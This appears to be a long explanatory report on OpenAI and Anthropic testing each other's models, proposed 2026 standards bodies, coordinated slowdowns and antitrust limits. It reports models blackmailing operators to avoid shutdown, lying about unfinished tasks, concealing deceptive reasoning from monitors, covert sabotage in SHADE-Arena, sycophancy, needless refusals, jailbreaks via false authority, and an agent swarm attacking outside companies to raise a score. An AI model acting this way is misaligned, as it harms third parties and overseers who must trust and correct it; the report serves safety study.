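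In its other jailbreak test, which was closer to everyday use, OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, then tried to argue it out of this rule. Far-fetched stories failed against every model, but calm, believable claims of authority worked much better, and the most effective got past six of the seven model set-ups. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning, so the advantage reasoning models had in other tests was not universal.

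The two best performers, Sonnet 4 and o3, also had different weaknesses. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy but was more likely to believe that the rules had changed during the conversation, while o3 showed the opposite pattern. This difference could be more useful to a developer than the overall scores because it shows which kinds of argument to include in further training.

### Refusing to answer or answering wrongly

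AI models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present invented facts as true. OpenAI tested for this by asking models for details about real people and giving them a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. It switched off web browsing, so the models had to rely on what they learned in training. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while its own models nearly always attempted the SimpleQA questions.

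Because they refused many questions, the Claude models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The error rate can therefore be misleading, as OpenAI's figures for music questions show. Opus 4 refused 62% of these questions and was right on 50% of those it answered. Sonnet 4 refused 81% and was right on only 25% of the rest. For every 100 questions, Opus 4 gave about 19 right answers and 19 wrong ones, while Sonnet 4 gave about 5 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

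| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Share of attempted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 62 | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| Sonnet 4 | 81 | 5 | 14 | 25% |

Sonnet 4 has the lower hallucination rate, with 14 wrong answers against 19. But the answers it does give are less reliable, because three out of four are wrong.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Using the unrounded figures, Opus 4 scores 19 − 19*k* and Sonnet 4 scores 4.75 − 14.25*k*, so Opus 4 is ahead when *k* is below 3. When *k* is above 1, both scores are negative, and a model that refused every question would beat them both.

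On SimpleQA as a whole, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The main difference was that the Claude models answered less often, so they look safer if a company publishes only the number of errors, and o3 looks more knowledgeable if it publishes only the number of correct answers.

On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also hallucinated more. GPT-4o did best overall. The test treats any answer with even one wrong detail as a hallucination, so a long biography with a single wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one. OpenAI also acknowledged that all the models do extremely well on these questions when they can search the web. The results are therefore little help in choosing a chatbot with web access.

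### Tests for scheming

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on 13 simulated work tasks that tempt a model to deceive people. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then finds that using it would produce a much better result. In another, it receives an impossible programming job and may falsely report that it has finished. The researchers ran each task 100 times per model and recorded any misconduct and any lies about it.

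o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off, and o4-mini was similarly weak. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though it had developed nearly all the tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. Tasks designed to exploit Claude's weaknesses might have produced a worse result for Anthropic.

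The average across tasks can also hide how scheming is distributed among them. A model that schemes in 65% of runs on one task and never on the other twelve averages 5%, as does a model that schemes in 5% of runs on every task. The first has a serious weakness that its developer can look for, while the second is slightly unreliable on every task. OpenAI therefore also counted how many tasks fell below certain rates.

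Its researchers also read the models' reasoning and found that o3 usually wrote openly that it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided such words while doing much the same thing. A monitor that looks for explicit plans to deceive would therefore catch o3 more easily. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

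Anthropic relied more on open-ended conversations. In one method, AI agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated interactions with each model. In another, an investigating agent with more freedom to pursue anything suspicious carried out 50 investigations per model, each about 100 turns long. Researchers also built fictional situations by hand in which a model could leak documents, deny someone medical care or blackmail an employee.

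The models differed most clearly on misuse. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug production, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* noted that a direct request was usually enough, and that a model that had started to help generally continued. Claude Opus 4 resisted such requests better, though not perfectly.

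The result for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is fairly convincing because the same two models also did worst in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which used a different method. The results for o4-mini are more puzzling, since it resisted most of OpenAI's disguised requests but cooperated readily in Anthropic's simulations, some of which gave it permissive instructions. A good score on a fixed set of attacks evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse in a longer conversation.

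Anthropic also looked for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth, and found some in all the models. In the worst cases, a model at first challenged a simulated user's delusions but then began to confirm them. This happened most often with Anthropic's own Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

All the models occasionally tried to report large-scale crimes by the fictional organisation they worked for, and Opus 4 did so slightly more than the others. In the self-preservation tests, every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid a shutdown. The researchers had given the models a clear opportunity and a strong motive, so the results are weak evidence of how often they would attempt blackmail in normal use.

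Anthropic tested for sabotage with SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without alerting a monitor. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the Claude models' greater general skill at long tasks, and found o4-mini relatively effective after adjusting for that skill.

The raw figures measure how often a model succeeds at sabotage, while the adjusted figures compare that with its success at ordinary tasks. Suppose one model completes 80% of ordinary tasks and 20% of sabotage tasks, while a weaker model completes 40% and 16%. The stronger model is more dangerous today. But the weaker model's success rate at sabotage is 40% of its rate at ordinary tasks, compared with 25% for the stronger model, which could be a warning about the weaker model's more capable successors.

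Anthropic concluded that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in most of the areas tested. Anthropic was not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control by any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

o3 was, however, the model that most often refused requests without good reason, in about 4% of extreme edge cases. Sonnet 4 did so in less than 1%. This looks like the reverse of OpenAI's result on factual questions, where the Claude models refused far more often than o3. But a refusal to guess a date and a refusal to help with a suspicious request come from different kinds of caution, and neither test alone could show which company's models refuse too much.

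### Limits of the comparison

Each company knew its own models much better than its competitor's. OpenAI's models, for instance, accept a separate developer message, in which the business building an application sets the application's rules. With this message, o3 scored above 0.98 in the tutor test and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75. OpenAI left developer messages out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI's models appeared weaker than they might be in a well-built product.

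Anthropic's tests also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Most of the tests gave the model its instructions and tools as plain text, against OpenAI's advice for using its API, which may have particularly hurt the reasoning models. Some tests also depended on writing the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API doesn't let outsiders do. A developer could reduce these problems by lending the testers an engineer, but the testers would then depend more on the company they were judging.

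Tests that a company develops on its own models can also distort the results by making a competitor's model look better. A company that has spent months looking for weaknesses in its own model will have many tests that it fails, while nobody has searched the competitor's model as carefully. This may partly explain why Claude led OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions and why o3 beat Opus 4 in Anthropic's report. It can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly in both companies' tests.

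Both companies warned against treating the results as predictions. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) explained that Anthropic was looking for the most worrying things that models might try, not estimating how likely such situations were in practice. OpenAI said its test settings were deliberately difficult and cautioned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them.

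Another problem is that Claude models summarised and scored much of the material in Anthropic's tests, including conversations with other Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this could introduce bias. A grader might, for example, give higher scores to answers written in its own style. The companies could check for this by having OpenAI's and Anthropic's graders score the same conversations separately, then asking people to judge the cases where the scores differ.

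Each company also had a commercial interest in the results. VentureBeat reported that they wanted the exercise to help businesses choose between models, so a developer could lose customers over a bad result. OpenAI mentioned several times in its report that GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested, had already improved on the faults under discussion. Both companies also made admissions against their own interest, which are among the more credible findings. Anthropic published results in which an OpenAI model did better than its own, and OpenAI corrected grading errors that had made Claude look worse.

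A reciprocal exercise gives both sides a reason to be fair, since each is about to publish results on the other, but it might also encourage both to be lenient. Outside evaluators don't fully solve this problem, because they depend on the developers for access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought considerable control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. A large competitor can refuse such terms more easily than a small evaluator can.

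According to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025), the exercise was also meant to find blind spots in each company's own testing. OpenAI's account provides only modest evidence that it found any. Most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified matched problems OpenAI was already working on. The clearest additions were tests on subjects OpenAI's programme didn't emphasise, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. Confirmation from a competitor still has some value to outsiders, who would otherwise have to rely on OpenAI's word.

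### The dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude

Between the tests and the publication of the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms of service that prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products. Both companies said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety exercise, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic still allowed OpenAI to use the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

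The exception shows that the companies could maintain a safety arrangement during a commercial dispute. Its limits are hard to enforce, though, because Anthropic can see OpenAI's requests but not whether OpenAI's product team uses the answers.

The risk of copying is easier to control, because safety tests require relatively few requests. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used about 1,200 attempts per model, and its scheming tests used 1,300 runs, each with several steps. The smallest of the three copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved more than 150,000 exchanges. A limit on requests could therefore allow a serious evaluation while making large-scale copying difficult.

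### The 2026 deal that the companies abandoned

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September, when OpenAI was reconsidering its safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarised the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have tested the other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. They would have had API access to commercially available models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

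*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Based on his analysis of the companies' incentives, Ehsan suggests that trade secrets, copying and legal liability may have been obstacles. Neither company has confirmed that any of these ended the talks.

Trade secrets seem the weakest of the three explanations for this deal, since it covered only models that paying customers could already use. A tester might still learn more than a customer if the developer relaxed its safeguards, as both companies did in 2025. The companies promised not to keep data, to address copying, but neither could easily check that the other had complied.

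Liability is harder to solve. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous fault and OpenAI kept selling the model, anyone the model later harmed could use the warning in court. Ehsan argues that the first company to accept such tests takes on a risk that competitors avoid by staying out, and that only a rule for every company would remove this disadvantage. However, the same legal pressure would give a company a strong reason to fix the fault, which is much of the purpose of testing. Mandatory tests would also cost smaller developers proportionately more, and two leading companies that certified each other could make it harder for others to compete.

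In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed testing at an earlier stage, with rival companies reviewing frontier models before release and the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. As an immediate step, he suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. He proposed mutual testing again in September, as ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reported. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

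A review before release could catch a fault before anyone exploits it, which neither the 2025 exercise nor the abandoned deal could do. It would also reveal to competitors what a new model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, which are among the things companies guard most closely. As a compromise, the developer could let a few of the competitor's safety researchers test the model on the developer's premises and bar them from discussing anything but the faults they find. This would still require more trust than the two companies showed each other in 2026.

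### Testing a competitor without an agreement

Companies can also test each other's public models without arranging an exchange. In July 2026, Anthropic published simulations that covered at least 14 models, including its own and ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It looked for four kinds of failure, which fall into two groups. In harmful compliance, the model carries out a user's harmful request. In agentic misalignment, it acts on its own motive against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another AI model or influencing an evaluation.

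Anthropic's tests of other companies' models cover far more companies than the 2025 exercise, but the testing goes in only one direction. Google DeepMind and the others didn't choose any of the tests, and there are no matching published results from their own tests of Claude. Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Competitors and independent researchers can use it to run similar tests on Claude with their own scenarios.

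The dispute over Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 shows why an agreement might still be useful. It could give the developer a fixed period to reproduce a fault and respond, and specify when the tester may report the fault to the government.

Common methods would make these tests easier to repeat. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI recommended more standardised testing tools. In September 2026 it said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies were also planning common testing standards at the time.

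## The 2026 proposals for a joint standards body and a coordinated slowdown

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint standards body, and Anthropic described the conditions under which it would slow down alongside its competitors. In September, six companies also made safety promises to the White House. By early December those promises had deadlines, but the companies had not opened the standards body or agreed to slow down together.

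### From Anthropic's June essay to the September talks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from 4 June, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. In one safety project, two human researchers closed about 23% of a performance gap in a week. Claude agents later closed 97% of it, though people still chose the problem and the scoring. Anthropic didn't think full self-improvement was inevitable, but warned that it could come before most institutions were ready.

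If systems existed for checking on developers around the world, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and it expected to join one but didn't promise to. Fortune (2026) overstated this position by describing the company as urging an industry-wide pause. The checking systems didn't exist, and the condition would not be met if even one developer near the frontier kept going.

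In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Fortune (2026) reported.

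By then an accident at OpenAI had made the danger more concrete. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to get a better score by attacking outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in early September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety bars.

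Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training processes. Anthropic committed to this alone.
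2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, while President Trump called fears about AI's existential risks a hoax. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, Claims Journal reported. The same day, OpenAI said that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The essay gave the three companies a public argument for these talks, but they had begun discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards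 Body*.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the proposed authority's functions. The authority would support outside testing of models before deployment and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.

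This last function could be important because the Frontier Model Forum's members still define their cyber thresholds differently. If the authority decided what counted as "meaningful" help to an attacker, an auditor could apply the same definition to Google's model and to OpenAI's.

Suppose Google finishes a new model under such a system. A certified auditor tests it before release and finds that the agents sometimes break out of their test environment. Google has to delay the model or add safeguards, and may also have to report the escape as an incident. The published accounts don't specify who would receive that report. If only the authority's staff received it, competitors might learn nothing from it. If the other members received it, they would learn of a fault that their own models might share, but they would also learn about an unreleased product.

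The companies had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some of this work. Some members of the working group thought it lacked the resources for the growing workload and wanted to supplement its tests, but the group had not settled how to divide the work.

The candidates for the top posts suggest that the companies wanted people with standing in both political parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The companies had not yet approached all the candidates. A respected chief executive would make the authority more credible, but its independence would depend more on who pays for it and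 who can dismiss its chief executive.

### FINRA's model without a government supervisor

According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules. The brokers fund it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

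| | FINRA | Standards authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it of nearly every broker that deals with the public | Undecided, with no law requiring it |
| Approval of rules | The SEC must approve most rules | No government approval |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Not set out |

Supervision gives FINRA much of its power. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, so the threat of expulsion is serious. A company that left the AI authority could still sell its models. Customers might provide some pressure instead, for example if banks or insurers bought only certified models, but they would have to value certification more than price or capability.

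The law also bars FINRA's rules from burdening competition more than their purpose requires, and the SEC must consider this before approving them. Without such a check, the three founders could choose tests that favour themselves over smaller rivals, perhaps unintentionally, because they know their own tests best.

The three companies originally planned to involve the government. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. A later government could still adopt the authority's standards or put it under an agency. Unless that happens, the plan has FINRA's industry funding and expertise without the public body that makes them acceptable.

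### Open models and Nvidia's alliance

The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models and need an assessment. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though their models could fall under the standards later if they became capable enough. Assessment before release is especially important for open models, because anyone can download and change their weights, and the developer can't withdraw a dangerous model afterwards. Leaving open models out at first is hard to justify on safety grounds if they are close to the frontier threshold.

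Some people in the industry have the opposite worry, that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have little say in its rules. Both could happen if open-model developers stay outside while the three founders write the standards, and later have to meet those standards themselves.

Companies that distrust this arrangement can work instead with the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose launch Nvidia led in July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join at launch. As its name suggests, the alliance treats openness and security as compatible aims, whereas the three companies' plan starts from controls on the most capable models before release. The alliance also suits Nvidia's business, because Nvidia sells chips to developers of every size and publishes its own models, so it gains when many companies can build AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell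 access to closed models, and strict tests before release would probably disrupt their business less than that of a company whose models anyone can copy.

### The White House Accord

Five days after the report on the standards authority, President Trump announced a different arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

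The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had opposed the earlier plan for a regulator, and Zuckerberg helped draft it. Their involvement probably explains both its wide support and its modest demands. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

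The accord had four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column below is an inference from the wording.

| Commitment | Deadline | What competitors would learn |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Nothing in particular |
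| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Nothing, unless the findings become public |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Whatever the roadmap discloses |
| Review by an independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Nothing in particular |

None of these dated commitments requires a company to share information with a competitor. They also don't clearly require companies to use the same controls, because the minimum standards are internal. OpenAI and Meta could both meet the commitments while having quite different rules about, for example, when an agent may use the internet. The accord is therefore closer to the parallel promises made in Seoul than to the Forum's information-sharing agreement.

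It could still lead indirectly to some sharing. An auditor hired by several of the companies would see which controls worked best and could recommend them to the others without naming their source. Accountants similarly spread good practice between competing clients.

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, before the body that is supposed to certify AI auditors exists, so each will have to decide for itself who is qualified. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The January deadline for internal standards is a better test, since an outsider could at least ask to see the standards.

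### Limits and disclosures in a coordinated slowdown

The companies' leaders use "slowdown", "pause" and "pacing" to mean different things. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Amodei means that, while training continues, companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders should confirm that they do.

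In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This seems to conflict with the June essay, in which his company, Anthropic, said the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. The June essay was about a pause that everyone could verify, while in November Amodei may have meant one that authoritarian states would ignore. Still, a competitor deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's offer would want to know which position applies.

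Amodei's November plan for legislation distinguishes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" from pacing the frontier in general. An agreement between companies would have to be equally specific about what it limits. The table lists some possible limits and what it would take to check them.

| Possible limit | Evidence that a company has complied | What the evidence could reveal |
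|---|---|---|
| The size of training runs | Records of chip use in its data centres | How much hardware it has and how large its next model will be |
| AI's part in AI research | Logs of what its research agents do | Its research methods and current projects |
| A minimum period for safety work | The dates on which training and testing ended | Roughly when it plans to release the model |
| The release of models above a capability threshold | Test results for unreleased models | How far ahead or behind it is |

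The companies have kept nearly all the information in the right-hand column out of their existing agreements. Embedded evaluators could confirm compliance without passing this information to rivals. For example, an evaluator inside OpenAI could look at the chip records and tell Anthropic only that OpenAI had kept to the limit. Amodei reports that Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. However, a rival may not trust a favourable report if companies control what evaluators may publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic have sought to do.

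In a television interview on 13 September, Amodei compared evaluators to food inspectors and suggested that they tell companies what pace of development evaluators can keep up with, which could also help set an upper limit on speed. He wanted companies to agree on standards for releases, and perhaps on their pace, but only with the government taking part, according to 龙, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. One reason is that it may be illegal for competitors to limit output together. Lehane, by contrast, saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the companies' work on safety.

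A slowdown could instead begin only when a test finds something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett proposed this in *Coordinated pausing*, before the current debate. In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the others, once notified, pause related work. They resume once adequate precautions are in place. This answers one of the questions Anthropic left open in June, which was what should trigger a pause. However, the company with the most advanced model reveals the most, because rivals learn from each failed test what the model can do. That company might then be tempted to choose an easier test.

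### Why no company wants to stop alone

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gains 3 points, and if both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each company gains one more point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1 point each instead of 3.

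An agreement to slow down helps only if the companies can check on each other. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 points if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. If a company that cheats is caught with probability *p*, after which both race, it can expect 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. This is less than 3 when *p* is above one third, so even fairly poor checks are enough to deter cheating. But if racing alone is worth 10 points, a cheat can expect 10 − 9*p*, and the chance of detection has to be above about 78%.

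The numbers are invented, but they show why checking matters more as the gain from cheating grows. Anthropic thinks the incentive to cheat would be enormous, because whoever continued in secret could take the lead. It also thinks training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Outsiders can find the huge data centres that the largest runs need, but they can't tell from a building's exterior whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers.

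Real companies differ from those in the example because a disaster could hurt the winner too. A company that thinks this is likely may slow down regardless of what the others do. OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down. Such steps are useful, but a pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead for a year.

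Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company alone would change which company leads without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to a short delay for extra testing, which would give other companies an example to follow. Amodei himself argues in his November essay that good practices spread this way, because job candidates and customers start asking competitors for them.

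Another problem with a slowdown limited to democratic countries is that the extra time gained for safety work before rivals catch up equals the lead, however much the companies slow down. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and decide to work at half speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they catch up in 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they have gained eight months for safety work. At a quarter of full speed, they would lose their lead sooner but still gain eight months.

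Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. On this simple model, American companies could take that time without falling behind only if their lead were at least as long or Chinese developers slowed down too. In practice a shorter lead might be enough, because some Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Defences against copying would then be part of the case for a slowdown. But coordination with authoritarian governments, the third and last of Amodei's steps, is more important than its position suggests.

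### Arguments over self-regulation

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised AI companies policing themselves, Stan reported. A person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work was sceptical of the new authority for another reason, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up an organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Forum's record gives this view some support, since it has published papers for three years without producing a common threshold.

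*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps left by voluntary promises, including independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, and the power to stop a developer. The planned standards authority could help with verification and reporting, but it could hardly stop a developer, because the companies that set it up can also leave it.

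In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) thinks Amodei should have gone further. Amodei's admission that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models supports this view, because an evaluator may see everything a company does and still not know whether its model is safe.

The best argument for self-regulation is that the companies can start now. In September, Bloomberg reported that Congress had only a slim chance of passing any AI proposal before the end of the year. The companies' staff also know the most about how models fail, and tests the companies develop together could later become the basis of a law. Lehane cited airlines as competitors that help each other with safety. That comparison supports sharing better than it supports an authority without public oversight, because American airlines cooperate under a government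 regulator that can ground their planes.

The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have each published a plan in which independent outsiders test frontier models before release and a single body certifies compliance. It says the plans differ mainly on how much power the US government should have. None of the three leaders claims that voluntary standards are sufficient, so the standards authority is partly a substitute for a government body they failed to get.

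*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious alternatives that were before Congress by December. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring approval before any advanced model is released.

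Any of these would compel the companies to comply, which their own plan does not. A regulator would still need tests, definitions and qualified auditors, and an industry body could have these ready by the time a law passed. But a working industry body, even a weak one, could make it easier for Congress to put off passing a law.

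## What antitrust law allows competitors to do together on safety

Amodei worried that an agreement on the pace of AI development might be illegal, while Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver for safety work. Both could be right, because antitrust law treats a warning about a jailbreak very differently from a promise to stop training models. American and European law let competitors cooperate extensively on safety, but companies risk breaking the law when they learn each other's commercial plans or agree to hold back products.

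### Agreements that courts condemn outright and agreements they weigh

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court pointed out in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the Act can't be taken literally, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints.

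A plaintiff first has to show that there was an agreement. If OpenAI delays a model because its own tests went badly, there is no agreement, and Section 1 doesn't apply even if Google later does the same. However, a court can infer an unwritten agreement from what companies said and did.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means that the court doesn't consider the companies' reasons. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which has three steps, according to *Antitrust Leading Case* (2021). Suppose three AI companies agree to release only models that one particular laboratory has tested, and a smaller developer sues them:

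1. The developer must prove a substantial harm to competition. It might show that the test takes four months and has driven several small companies out of the market.
2. The companies must then show a benefit to competition. They might show that hospitals buy more AI products because they trust the test.
3. The developer can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would bring the same benefit, such as accepting tests from any qualified laboratory.

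The last step decided *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what American colleges could give student athletes. The limits helped to distinguish college sport from professional sport, but the colleges could have done this without restricting education-related benefits. The Supreme Court also rejected a test requiring the least restrictive rule possible, as Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling* explains. If AI companies agree on a safety rule, it therefore doesn't have to be the least restrictive one.

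The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the actual damages.

### When an exchange of information breaks the law

Companies can break Section 1 by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told each other their latest prices on request. They had agreed only to exchange the information, but the exchange kept prices stable.

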